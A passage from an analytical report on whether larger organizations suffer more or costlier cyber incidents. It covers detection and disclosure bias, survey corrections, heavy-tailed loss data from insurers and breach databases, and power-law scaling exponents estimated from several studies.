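incidents in the record = incidents that occur × share noticed × share of those disclosed × share of those recorded

Size can affect every factor. The following invented example begins with the same number of incidents at small and large firms.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Large ÷ small |
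|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Noticed | 500 (50%) | 800 (80%) | 1.6 |
| Disclosed | 50 (10% of those noticed) | 240 (30%) | 4.8 |
| Recorded | 10 (20% of those disclosed) | 120 (50%) | 12 |

Large and small firms differ by no more than a factor of three at any stage, but a researcher with only the last row would conclude that large firms have 12 times the risk. A database of public incidents measures that last row, while an anonymous survey measures something close to the second if respondents tell the truth.

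Whether an attack is noticed depends on the type of attack as well as the victim. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they want to be paid. Intruders who copy files try to leave no trace, and the long dwell times in espionage cases suggest that they often go unnoticed for months, even at organizations that can afford professional investigators. Large firms are more likely to have staff and software looking for such intruders. DSIT suggests that the lower rates among micro and small businesses may reflect weaker monitoring, and its interviews are consistent with this. One large business reported that its systems blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week, while a small IT firm did not track attempts systematically. DSIT could not tell whether the increase in phishing that larger organizations perceived came from more attacks or from better detection software.

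Large organizations can also underreport incidents because the person answering the survey may not know about all of them. The owner of a five-person firm probably hears about every computer problem, but someone answering a telephone survey for a group with 20,000 employees may know nothing about an incident at a foreign subsidiary.

Voluntary disclosure is uncommon. In the UK survey, 40% of affected businesses reported their most disruptive breach or attack to anyone outside the organization, including their own IT provider. Among the 204 businesses in the sample that had told someone other than a provider or parent company, 26% had told a bank or card company, 6% the police and 2% the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator. That 2% is about four businesses, out of more than 1,000 that had told the interviewers of a breach or attack. Of the businesses that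 told no one outside the organization, 72% did not think the event was significant enough to report, and 10% did not know whom to tell.

Breach-notification laws require some disclosures, but their thresholds leave out many small organizations. These laws also mostly cover personal data, so an organization of any size may not have to report the theft of a design or source code.

Listed companies also have a disclosure duty that most small firms, being private, do not. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Smaller listed companies may be more likely to disclose a loss of a given size, since $5 million could be material to a small company and trivial to a large one.

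Recording a breach in a database depends on a researcher finding the disclosure and being able to identify the victim's size. Journalists and lawyers are more likely to follow up a breach at a well-known company than one at a local accounting firm, and each article or lawsuit gives researchers another chance to find it.

### The break-even for missed incidents

If micro and large businesses in the UK really had the same chance of a breach or attack, affected micro businesses would have to be 61% as likely as affected large ones to notice (42/69) for detection alone to explain the whole gap. If every affected large business noticed, the true rate would be 69% for both sizes, and 39% of affected micro businesses would have noticed none of their breaches or attacks.

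The calculation does not require every affected large business to have noticed an incident. If only 90% did, the true rate among large businesses would be about 77%, and the break-even for micro businesses would be 55%, which is still 61% of the large businesses' 90%.

The 61% applies to affected businesses, not individual incidents, because a business needs to notice only one incident to answer yes. If incidents occur independently and at random, the share of businesses that notice at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number noticed per business. The survey results imply an m of 0.54 for micro businesses and 1.17 for large ones. The break-even for individual incidents is then 47%, meaning that micro businesses would notice 47% as large a share of their incidents as large businesses do. Real incidents cluster (29% of affected businesses had one at least weekly), which probably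 lowers the break-even further.

The same division gives a break-even for the other measures, again by affected organization:

| Measure | Smaller organizations | Larger organizations | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, micro vs. large businesses | 42% | 69% | 61% |
| Any breach or attack, lowest- vs. highest-income charities | 22% | 57% | 39% |
| Any cyber crime, micro vs. large businesses | 17% | 48% | 35% |
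| Non-phishing cyber crime, all vs. large businesses | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| Ransomware including attempts, all vs. large businesses | 1% | 7% | 14% |

A 61% break-even is plausible when the typical incident is a phishing email that somebody has to recognize and remember up to a year later. It is less plausible that victims miss half of the successful non-phishing crimes that large businesses would notice, since these include ransom demands and website outages. But they also include break-ins with no obvious signs, and the 3% and 6% figures are too imprecise to settle the question.

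### The Bank of Italy's correction

The break-even shows what would remove the gap, not how many incidents small firms actually miss. In *Cyber attacks*, Biancotti (2017) tried to estimate that number from the Bank of Italy's business surveys. The sample was 4,271 randomly selected industrial and service firms with at least 20 employees, outside finance, health care and education. In autumn 2016 the bank asked how many cyber attacks each firm had suffered in the past year, counting only attacks that affected its systems or data, however slightly or briefly. Unlike the main UK question, this excludes phishing emails that nobody acted on.

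About 30% of firms reported an attack. The share rose only slightly with size, from 29% of firms with 20 to 49 employees to 35% of those with 500 or more. But 26% of the largest firms chose "I don't know / I refuse to answer", compared with 8% of the smallest. Among firms that did answer, 32% of the smallest and 47% of the largest reported an attack.

Biancotti set out what a firm's reply could mean when a survey asks whether it has been attacked. The only realistic explanation for a "yes" is that the firm was attacked and noticed. A "no" could mean that there was no attack, that the firm missed one, or that it chose to hide one. A refusal to answer is equally ambiguous.

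To find the "no" answers that might reflect a missed attack, Biancotti used a question from the same survey about what respondents knew of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed US-EU trade agreement that was often in the news. Knowing about the agreement should not affect whether hackers attack a firm. But Biancotti reasoned that someone who had never heard of it probably did not follow the news and might also know little about cyber threats.

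The correction then had three steps:

1. Biancotti deleted the answers of firms that reported no attack and whose respondent had never heard of the agreement.
2. From the remaining answers, a logistic regression estimated each firm's probability of an attack, using its size, region, industry, exports and how difficult the respondent had found the survey.
3. For every deleted or missing answer, a random draw with that probability decided whether to count the firm as attacked. Biancotti averaged five such draws.

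A separate correction for firms' reluctance to disclose attacks counted every non-responding firm as attacked. The justification was that non-response was 3.6 times as high on this question as on one about who managed the firm's security, and more than five times as high among the largest firms.

| Employees | Reported an attack | Missing answers filled in | Also corrected for missed attacks | Also counting every non-answer as an attack |
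|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–49 | 29.2% | 32.0% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| 50–199 | 31.3% | 35.6% | 42.0% | 48.4% |
| 200–499 | 36.7% | 43.2% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| 500 or more | 34.8% | 46.3% | 46.8% | 62.8% |
| Largest ÷ smallest | 1.19 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.47 |

Correcting for missed attacks reduces the gap between the largest and smallest firms from 14 percentage points to 9. Then correcting for firms' reluctance to disclose attacks widens it to 20 points. Small firms seem to miss attacks, which makes the gap look larger in a survey, while large firms seem to keep quiet about them, which makes it look smaller.

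Biancotti also tried deleting the "no" answers of foreign-controlled firms, which might not want to admit weaknesses to the host country's authorities. Combined with the other corrections, this gives a ratio of up to about 1.7 between the largest and smallest firms. None of the published versions reverses the gradient or brings the ratio below about 1.2.

These numbers are better understood as scenarios than as measurements. Deleting only "no" answers raises the estimated rate whether or not anybody missed an attack. Suppose 30 of 100 firms had an attack and all 30 noticed. If we delete 20 of the 70 truthful "no" answers at random, 30 of the remaining 80 firms, or 37.5%, report an attack. Filling in the 20 gaps at that rate gives 37.5% for the whole sample, although the true rate is 30%. Biancotti deleted roughly 780 answers in this way, and acknowledges that many of the differences between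 groups follow directly from how the corrections work.

The link between the trade question and detection is also weak. In the full-sample regression, the published coefficient is −0.010 with a standard error of 0.044, which would mean practically no effect, but the table marks it as statistically significant, so it may be a misprint for −0.100. In the smaller sample, where Biancotti could also control for the share of skilled workers, the effect is not significant.

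On the other hand, the correction could be too small, because it only brings poorly informed firms up to the rate that better-informed firms report, and those firms miss attacks too. Security budgets were modest almost everywhere. In *The price of cyber (in)security*, Biancotti (2017) put median spending on prevention in 2016 at €4,530, and at €3,120 for small firms, too little to pay anyone to watch a network.

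The reticence correction is probably too strong, because the bank offered "I don't know" and "I refuse to answer" as a single option. Respondents were typically executives or administrators, and in a large company some of them may not have known about an attack. The ratio would be 1.19, as in the first column, if none of the firms that chose this option had been attacked, and about 1.65 if all of them had and no firm missed an attack.

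### How much detection can explain

The Italian correction implies that the smallest firms' detection rate was about 85% of the largest firms' rate. If the same were true in the UK, the corrected rate for micro businesses would be about 50% instead of 42%, and differences in detection would explain a little over a quarter of the gap with large businesses. The real share is probably higher, because Italy's smallest group begins at 20 employees while UK micro businesses have fewer than 10, and because a blocked phishing attempt is easier to overlook than an attack that did damage. Differences in detection could plausibly explain anywhere from a quarter to all of the UK gap in breaches and attacks.

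Unnoticed incidents are less likely to explain the whole gap in cyber crime between micro and large businesses. Even if the share of crimes that micro businesses noticed was only 61% of the share that large businesses noticed, the corrected rate for micro businesses would be 28%, well below the 48% for large businesses.

Differences in detection cannot come close to explaining the gaps in public records, such as the 64-fold and 1,170-fold gaps between small and giant companies in Cyentia's data. Even if giant companies noticed every incident, small firms would have to miss more than 98% of theirs for detection alone to produce a 64-fold gap, and 99.9% to produce a 1,170-fold gap. Firms overlook ransom notes, stopped production and empty bank accounts far less often than that.

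The later stages, disclosure and recording, could have a much larger effect. If large firms notice 1.6 times as large a share of incidents, these two stages together would have to contribute a factor of about 39, or a little over 6 each, to produce the 64-fold gap. This is conceivable when comparing the world's most closely watched companies with private firms that few journalists have heard of. The 1,170-fold gap would require a factor of about 27 at each stage, which seems too large. Some of that gap is therefore probably real, but how much cannot be estimated from the UK and Italian surveys because neither reports separate figures for companies of that size.

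## Separating serious breaches from frequent ones

A breach count gives equal weight to an invoice mailed to the wrong customer and the theft of an entire customer database. To find out whether larger organizations have serious breaches more often, we also need data on the share of breaches that are serious, because that share could rise or fall with size. Most of the available data measure seriousness in money.

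### Heavy-tailed losses

A few incidents cost far more than the rest. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger losses falls more slowly than exponentially. In the Cyentia Institute's data for 2015 to 2024, the median known loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million, and 5% of losses exceeded $32 million.

If 99 breaches cost $100,000 each and one costs $50 million, the mean is about $600,000, six times what nearly every victim lost. Removing the $50 million breach would lower the mean to $100,000 and leave the median unchanged at $100,000.

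A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, describes the real figures fairly well. It has two convenient properties:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

95th percentile ÷ median = e^(1.645σ)

In Cyentia's data, the first ratio is 23, which gives a σ of 2.5, and the second is 53, which gives 2.4. With a σ between these values, about nine in ten incidents cost less than the mean, and the costliest 5% account for almost 80% of all losses. These figures are approximate because the real distribution has an extra bump of small losses, which the Cyentia Institute attributes mainly to accidental disclosures.

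The right statistic depends on what it is for. The median is what a typical victim loses, and the mean is what an insurer must collect per incident to break even. A company that wants to know whether it could survive a bad case needs a high percentile, which takes a lot of data to estimate. If 200 firms in a size class have known losses, the 95th percentile depends on about ten of them.

The median loss in Verizon's study of insurance claims was $83,000, and only 10% of losses exceeded $920,000. Verizon withheld the mean so that language models would not pick it up and spread it on social media, saying only that it has seven figures. The mean is therefore at least $1 million, which is more than the loss in at least 90% of claims.

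### Typical and extreme losses by size

Verizon's figures by organization size come from 24,873 of the 38,181 claims with recorded losses. The claims include outages as well as breaches, so the figures measure costly incidents in general.

| Annual revenue | Median loss | Share of revenue exceeded by the worst 2.5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million (SMBs) | about $38,000 | over 7% |
| $25 million to $250 million | about $96,000 | at most 2% |
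| Over $250 million | about $283,000 | at most 2% |

The median claim for large firms is about seven times the median for SMBs. The gap is much wider for extreme losses. The worst 2.5% of large firms' claims cost more than $22 million each, 22 times the equivalent figure for SMBs.

The Cyentia Institute found the same pattern in publicly known losses, although the amounts are much higher.

| Annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile |
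|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| Over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266 million |

The median rises 6-fold from the bottom tier to the top, and the 95th percentile rises 29-fold. The growth may stop among the largest companies. When Cyentia splits companies above $10 billion into two groups at $100 billion, their 95th percentiles are nearly the same, at $259 million and $269 million.

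Extreme losses probably grow faster with size because some costs depend on the size of the victim and others hardly do. More than 60% of the claims in Verizon's study include incident response, at a median cost of about $25,000. That is 0.5% of annual revenue for a firm with $5 million and 0.0025% for one with $1 billion. When criminals trick a company into paying a false invoice, they can steal only the amount of the invoice, and the median direct loss is about $50,000. But ransomware groups seem to base their demands on the victim's revenue, and a typical opening demand is 1.3% of it. A day of stopped production also costs a large manufacturer more than a small one. Business interruption appears in only about 10% of claims but makes up 22% of the losses.

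The ranking reverses when losses are measured as a share of revenue. A $9.1 million loss is more than 9% of revenue for every firm in Cyentia's bottom tier, while a $266 million loss is less than 2.7% for every firm in the top tier.

The two sources disagree about how large losses can get relative to revenue. The Cyentia Institute estimates that in 2024, the worst 5% of incidents across firms of all sizes cost more than 117% of the victim's annual revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% for the worst 2.5% of SMB insurance claims. Selection bias is probably the main reason. Most incidents in Cyentia's database have no loss figure, and a small firm whose loss ends up in court records has probably had an unusually bad breach. Insurance claims include far more of the ordinary cases.

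The way researchers find incidents can affect measured losses more than the size of the victims does. Cyentia also looked at 2024 incidents collected by Feedly, which monitors news and threat reports. Their median loss was $28.5 million, compared with $950,000 for that year's incidents in the main database. That 30-fold difference is much larger than the 6-fold difference between the medians of the smallest and largest firms. An analyst who took small-firm losses from one source and large-firm losses from the other would mostly be measuring the difference between the sources.

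### What deductibles and policy limits hide

Deductibles can make large firms' typical losses look worse than they are, because Verizon's figures leave out losses below the deductible. Suppose two firms each have nine incidents with the same losses: five of $20,000, three of $200,000 and one of $2 million. If the first firm has a $10,000 deductible, all nine losses are counted and its median is $20,000. If the second has a $100,000 deductible, only the four largest are counted and its median is $200,000.

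The claim counts suggest that this happens in practice. In Verizon's study, about 78% of SMB claims (11,996 of 15,431) have recorded losses, compared with 48% of all other claims, including those from firms of unknown revenue. Larger deductibles at larger firms would produce this pattern, though other differences between the claims could contribute. If more than half of large firms' claims are missing because the losses were small, the median of all their claims must be well below $283,000, and the sevenfold gap in medians overstates the difference. The extreme figure would also be somewhat inflated, because the worst 2.5% of claims with recorded losses would be only about the worst 1.2% of all claims.

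Policy limits have the opposite effect. Large companies often stack several policies in what insurers call a tower, where each policy starts paying where the one below it stops. Suppose a company loses $30 million, and three insurers each cover $10 million of it. The loss will appear as $10 million if only the bottom insurer contributes data, and as $20 million if the middle one does. Verizon cannot see the layers above the highest policy in its data, so it advises treating the losses it reports as "floors rather than ceilings". Towers matter little for SMBs, since only 1.5% of their claims involve an upper-layer policy, compared with 26% in healthcare.

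Claims data understate losses most for the most expensive incidents, because the recorded loss stops where the coverage runs out. Attacks and failures that spread through widely used software make up only 2% of claims, but the worst 2.5% of these each cost more than $100 million and exhausted their coverage. These limits lower the mean but not the 97.5th percentile for all claims, because the capped losses are still far above that percentile. Recent figures are also provisional, since about 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open and lawsuits can add costs years later.

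Each incident therefore cost at least as much as its recorded loss. However, the typical incident at a large firm may have cost less than the recorded median, because small claims are missing from the data and their absence raises the median.

Counting only claims above a fixed amount can reduce this problem. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) does this for claims from 2020 to 2024 and divides organizations at $2 billion in revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue is therefore small in this study but large in Verizon's.

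| | Under $2 billion | $2 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,936 | 235 |
| Claims of $5 million or more | 66 | 56 |
| Share of claims | 0.7% | 24% |

Smaller organizations made more of the claims that reached $5 million, but a claim from a large company was 32 times as likely to reach that amount. The smaller group must include roughly 2,000 claims from organizations of unknown revenue, since only 66% of all 10,402 claims came from organizations known to have revenue below $2 billion. Leaving out those 2,000 would make little difference, because even if all 66 of the smaller group's expensive claims came from organizations of known revenue, they would still be under 1% of the claims that remained.

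The 24% is probably too high as an estimate for all incidents at large companies, since a company with a $1 million deductible has little reason to file a claim for a $50,000 incident. The number of $5 million claims per policy would be a better measure, because a company would still file a claim for a loss that far above its deductible. The study doesn't include the policy counts needed to calculate this.

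NetDiligence's averages show how unstable a mean can be when losses are heavy-tailed. Among claims that included spending on crisis services, such as lawyers and forensic investigators, the average cost of an incident at a large company was $11.9 million across the five years but $4.9 million in 2024 alone. Only 115 large-company claims met this condition over the five years, so a few very expensive ones could account for the difference.

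### IBM's average cost of a breach

The best-known figure for the cost of a breach is an average, $4.99 million worldwide in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). That is a record and 12% more than the year before. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studies the breaches for IBM. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), IBM's report covers 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and the US average was $11.5 million.

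An average US breach in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* would be among the most expensive 2.5% of claims in Verizon's study, which start at about $5 million. The studies count different costs, which explains some of the gap. IBM includes employees' time and an estimate of the business lost when customers leave, while insurance may cover neither. The samples also differ. IBM covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, so an incident in which a thief diverted one payment would not qualify. IBM also thinks its sample leans towards organizations with more mature security or privacy programs.

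Participants in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) estimated each direct cost by marking a point on a line between a lower and an upper limit, rather than taking it from company accounts. IBM left breaches of more than a million records out of the average and simulated their costs separately, because only 17 organizations in the sample had one. Even the smallest of these, with 1 million to 10 million records, cost nearly nine times the overall average. The headline figure is a mean that excludes the smallest and largest breaches, so it is neither a typical loss nor the average over all breaches.

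IBM's study also cannot show how often breaches happen, because it includes only organizations that had one. The number of participants depends on recruitment and was 553 in 2023, 604 in 2024, 600 in 2025 and 602 in 2026. If the number of breaches worldwide doubled, Ponemon could still recruit about 600 victims. The share of small firms in the sample also doesn't show their share of breaches worldwide, because Ponemon tries to match each year's sample to earlier ones by headcount, industry and other characteristics. IBM's percentages for attacks on AI models have the same limitation, because they describe only organizations that had already had a breach.

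The most recent edition with costs by headcount is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2023). Its average costs, in millions of dollars, were:

| Employees | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | 2.95 | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| 500–1,000 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 3.29 |
| 1,001–5,000 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 4.87 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 5.10 | 5.18 | 4.33 |
| 10,001–25,000 | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.46 |
| More than 25,000 | 5.28 | 5.69 | 5.42 |

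IBM dropped its breakdown of breach costs by headcount in 2024 and did not bring it back in 2025. Its summary page for 2026 gives only the overall average, and the law firm's summary gives costs by country and industry but not by size. Anyone who quotes IBM's costs by headcount is therefore probably using data on breaches from March 2022 to March 2023 or earlier.

In 2023, a breach at an organization with more than 25,000 employees cost only 1.6 times as much as one at an organization with fewer than 500. Per employee, the cost was less than $217 at the largest organizations and more than $6,600 at the smallest. The difference in total cost is small partly because the 2023 study covered only breaches of 2,200 to 102,000 records. That range excludes the huge breaches that only organizations with a great deal of data can have, as well as the minor ones that are probably common at small firms.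 Limiting the comparison to breaches of similar size removes much of the effect of organization size on severity.

The year-to-year changes are also hard to trust. Between 2022 and 2023, the average cost rose by 20% for organizations with 1,001 to 5,000 employees and fell by 16% for the next larger group, which reversed which group had the higher average. IBM cannot calculate margins of error because it did not draw the sample scientifically. It also gives two figures for the largest organizations' average cost in 2022, $5.56 million and $5.69 million, one in the text and the other in the chart.

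### Which breaches count as serious

Whether small or large organizations have the more serious breaches depends on the definition of "serious". The following breaches are invented.

| Victim | Annual revenue | Loss | Share of revenue | Most valuable asset stolen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical clinic | $8 million | $600,000 | 7.5% | No |
| Retail chain | $10 billion | $25 million | 0.25% | No |
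| Chip designer | $500 million | $200,000 | 0.04% | Yes, its next design |

The retailer's breach is the most serious in dollars, the clinic's as a share of revenue, and the chip designer's by the asset lost.

**Dollar loss** makes large organizations look worse in every dataset here. It is the right measure for an insurer or anyone estimating total harm to an economy, but a fixed threshold is a much larger share of revenue for a small organization than for a large one. NetDiligence's $5 million threshold is 4.6% of average revenue in its smaller group ($108 million) and 0.04% in its larger one ($12.5 billion).

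Each breach at a small firm looks worse when its loss is measured as a share of revenue, which is the better guide to whether the victim will survive. But small firms also seem to have fewer breaches, so their yearly risk of a ruinous one may not be higher. Suppose a small firm has a 1% chance of an insurance claim each year, and 2.5% of its claims exceed 7% of revenue. Its yearly risk of a loss that large is 0.025%. A large firm with a 20% chance of a claim would face the same risk if one in 800 of its claims exceeded 7% of revenue. Verizon's percentiles stop at the worst 2.5%, or one in 40, so they don't show whether small or large firms face the higher risk.

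**Loss of the most valuable asset** is the definition that matters most to an organization protecting a secret, but financial data measure it worst. Verizon sorts losses into payments to attackers, business interruption, response and recovery, and liability to others. None of these includes the value of a stolen design to a competitor. If the thief copies the files quietly and production continues, the claim may cover little more than the cost of the investigation.

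IBM's 2025 study puts the cost of stolen intellectual property at $178 per record, the highest of any type of data. Counting records suits customer files better than secrets. At that rate, the chip designer's loss of a single design file would come to $178, and a database of losses would list the theft as a minor incident or omit it. The UK survey included a question about stolen trade secrets and intellectual property, but its figure for large businesses is based on about three respondents. None of these sources therefore show whether large organizations lose their most valuable secrets more or less often than small ones.

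## Estimating how fast breach risk grows with size

Comparing two or three size classes shows which one has more breaches, but a company that expects to grow tenfold needs to know how much its risk will rise along the way. The simplest model for this is a power law:

breaches per year = k × s^b

Here s is the organization's size, k is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic scales the relation is a straight line with slope b, so two size classes are enough for a rough estimate:

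b = log(ratio of breach frequencies) ÷ log(ratio of sizes)

The model predicts the expected number of breaches, which can exceed one a year, rather than the chance of having at least one.

| b | Breaches at a firm ten times as large | Breaches per unit of size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × | 0.10 × |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × | 0.32 × |
| 0.6 | 4.0 × | 0.40 × |
| 1 | 10 × | 1 × |
| 1.2 | 16 × | 1.6 × |

When b is between 0 and 1, breaches rise with size, but more slowly than size does. When b is 1, a large firm has as many breaches as a group of small firms with the same combined size. When b is above 1, breaches per dollar of business rise as a firm grows, so the large firm has more breaches than the group of small firms.

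### About 0.6 for listed companies

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, estimated b for 4,950 companies listed on US stock exchanges. They merged two public databases of personal-data breaches and found 735 breaches at 400 of these companies between 2006 and 2015. They measured size by market value in 2014 dollars, taken on the day before the breach for breached companies and on June 1, 2014 for the rest.

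They then compared the distribution of market values among all the companies with the distribution among victims, counting each victim once per breach. If size made no difference, the two would match. Dividing the second distribution by the first gives the relative breach frequency at each size, much like Cyentia's multiples but on a continuous scale. Between $100 million and $100 billion, the frequency rose roughly as s^0.6. Nine of the ten largest companies had at least one breach, and the bank HSBC had 17.

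With this exponent, a company ten times as large has about four times as many breaches (10^0.6 ≈ 4), or 40% as many per dollar of market value. Over the whole range, a thousandfold increase in size means about 63 times as many breaches but only 6% as many per dollar.

By the same numbers, if ten small firms have one breach each, a single firm ten times as large as each of them has four. In general, N small firms together have N^(1−b) times as many breaches as one firm N times the size of each, which is 2.5 times for N = 10. This describes companies as they exist today and does not show that ten firms could avoid six of their ten breaches by merging, since the merged company would start out with all ten sets of computers.

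The slope may also rise with company size, which the single figure of 0.6 does not show. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to each group, and the ratio of their two fitted curves has a slope of about 0.4 at $100 million and almost 0.9 at $100 billion. (These slopes are calculated from their published parameters and are not results they report.) The steepening may come from the choice of curve, because the ratio of two log-normal curves with different widths always bends in this way. If it is real, breaches per dollar hardly fall with size among the very largest companies.

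Publicity bias is a more serious problem. The databases rely on media reports and official disclosures, so the true exponent could well be below 0.6. Sector could matter too. Wheatley and colleagues found large differences between sectors but had too few breaches to separate the effects of sector and size.

### Frequency times severity

Larger companies also had larger breaches. For the 298 breaches of more than 1,000 records, Wheatley and colleagues estimated how quantiles of breach size change with market value, s. The 0.9 quantile, the size that only one breach in ten exceeds, grew as s^0.66 for companies worth up to $10 billion and then levelled off.

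If breach frequency grows as s^0.6 and the size of a big breach as s^0.66, their product grows as s^1.26. A company ten times as large would have four times as many breaches, each 4.6 times as large, and so lose about 18 times as many records. It would have fewer breaches than ten of the smaller companies combined but lose nearly twice as many records.

This product is only a rough guide, because the expected number of records lost is the frequency times the *mean* breach size. The 0.9 quantile can replace the mean only if breaches of every size grow at the same rate, but the study reports four different slopes. It is also inconsistent about which slope belongs to which quantile. The text assigns 0.66 to the 0.9 quantile, while a figure caption assigns 0.66 to the 0.3 quantile and 0.18 to the 0.9 quantile. The text is probably right, since its statement about which slopes are statistically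 significant fits the caption's p-values only if the caption lists them in reverse order. In that case, the median breach grows as s^0.23, and frequency times the median grows as s^0.83, which is slower than size. If the caption is right, frequency times the 0.9 quantile grows as s^0.78, also slower than size.

The two exponents also cover different ranges. Above $10 billion, big breaches stop growing with company size, so only the frequency exponent of 0.6 still applies.

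Harm is also not proportional to the number of records. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) cites an estimate that the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power 0.76. The exponent for the cost of a big breach would then be 0.66 × 0.76 ≈ 0.5, and the sum would be 1.1 instead of 1.26. But the estimate comes from breaches of up to about 100,000 records, and the biggest breaches are far larger.

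The severity exponent also seems to be unstable. Maillart and Sornette's earlier *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found an exponent above 1, meaning that the largest losses grew faster than linearly with organization size. One reason for the difference may be that it used only the largest breach in each size range. A size range with more breaches will usually have a larger maximum, even if organization size has no effect on severity. A few additional extreme breaches could also change the result, because in the 2016 data, breaches of more than 50,000 records were under 10% of events but accounted for over 99% of the records.

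### The largest sub-unit

Wheatley and colleagues offer two interpretations of an exponent near 0.6. The first is geometric. A cube's surface grows as its volume to the power 2/3, so a cube with eight times the volume of another has only four times the surface. If attackers can enter only through an organization's "surface", breaches might grow with size in a similar way.

In the second interpretation, Wheatley and colleagues suggest that a company's largest sub-unit, which may house the main IT system and most of the data, sets the risk for the whole company. Attackers usually break into one part of a company, as in the breaches of Sony's PlayStation Network in 2011 and its film studio in 2014. Wheatley and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Amaral and colleagues, which found that the number of sub-units in a firm grows as s^(1/3) and the size of the largest as s^(2/3). The exponent 2/3 is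 close to both 0.6 and 0.66.

The only evidence for this explanation is that the exponents match, because the study has no data on which sub-units attackers breached. Other explanations also fit. Suppose a company of size s has s^(1/3) sub-units, each of size s^(2/3). If every sub-unit had the same breach rate regardless of its size, b would be 1/3. If the rate were proportional to the sub-unit's size, b would be 1. If the rate grew as the sub-unit's size to the power 0.4, b would be exactly 0.6, with every sub-unit contributing to the company's breach rate. Wheatley and colleagues call their connection "pleasant, but simplistic", and the 2019 paper says a more direct analysis is still desirable.

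If the main system sets the risk, a company could reduce it by splitting that system up, and the 2016 study suggests decentralizing IT in big organizations to prevent the largest breaches. If every sub-unit adds risk, splitting the system would limit the size of each breach but probably increase the number of breaches.

### An exponent from Cyentia's revenue tiers

The Cyentia Institute does not publish a scaling exponent, but one can be calculated from its incident multiples. The calculation here uses only the tiers between $10 million and $100 billion, because the lowest and highest tiers are open-ended and have no obvious typical size. The $10 billion to $100 billion tier has firms about 1,000 times as large as the $10 million to $100 million tier. Its multiple was 77 in 2024, compared with 2.1 for the smaller firms:

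b = log(77 ÷ 2.1) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 0.52

Around 2009 the multiples were 530 and 1.6, which gives an exponent of 0.84. The exponent has therefore fallen from roughly 0.8 to roughly 0.5 over some 15 years. The recent figure is close to the 0.6 for listed companies, although Cyentia measures size by revenue and includes outages. Here too, the exponent varies somewhat with size. From one tier to the next, the 2024 exponent is 0.54, then 0.65, then 0.38. It is lowest among the largest firms, whereas the log-normal curves for listed companies were steepest there.

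Several things could bias the result:

- Publicity raises the exponent. If an incident in the upper tier is r times as likely to enter the database, the true exponent is lower by log(r) ÷ 3, using base-10 logarithms. With r = 10 it would be 0.19, and with r = 37 it would be zero.
- Counting subsidiaries' incidents against the parent company also raises it, as does including small firms that barely use computers in the denominator.
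- Firms within a tier are not evenly spread. The ratio of typical sizes could therefore differ from 1,000, in either direction.

Changes in disclosure could also explain why the exponent has fallen since 2009. The gap between the two tiers shrank from 331-fold to 37-fold, a factor of about nine. If small firms' incidents had become nine times as likely to be recorded, relative to large firms' incidents, the exponent would have fallen this much without any change in the underlying risk.

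The choice of denominator affects the exponent even more. When the denominator includes only firms already in the incident database, the exponent is 0.19 in Cyentia's 2025 appendix and 0.09 in its 2022 estimates. When it includes all registered US firms, the 2022 estimates imply an exponent of 0.50.

Surveys, which do not depend on publicity, give exponents near the bottom of this range. In Biancotti's corrected figures for Italy, the largest firms were between 1.2 and 1.7 times as likely to have had an attack as the smallest. If the largest were on average 50 times the size of the smallest (an assumption, since the survey gives only size bands), b would be between 0.05 and 0.14. The exponent for the number of attacks is somewhat higher, because a firm with many attacks is counted only once. Minor attacks, which the survey includes, may hit firms of all sizes while the rate of serious ones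 rises faster with size, or publicity may account for most of the difference between 0.1 and 0.6. The data cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Regressions that hold other traits constant

Large firms differ from small ones in many other ways, such as industry, age and profitability. A regression can estimate the effect of size among firms that are similar in the other traits the researchers measured.

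Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, studied 307 attacks on 224 listed US companies from 2005 to 2017. They included only attacks by outsiders that exposed personal information, because notification laws cover those. Companies had such an attack in 259 of about 55,000 company-years, or 0.47%. The median victim had $10.3 billion in assets, compared with $0.8 billion for the other companies.

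Kamiya and colleagues used a probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a company would have an attack in a given year. In four versions with different control variables, the coefficient on size (the logarithm of total assets) ranged from 0.165 to 0.241 and was always highly significant. In the first version, where the coefficient is 0.203, ten times the assets would raise a company's yearly risk from the average of 0.47% to about 1.7%, or 3.5 times as much. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.55, and the four versions together give 0.45 to 0.64. These exponents hold only near the average risk, because a probit model has no single exponent.

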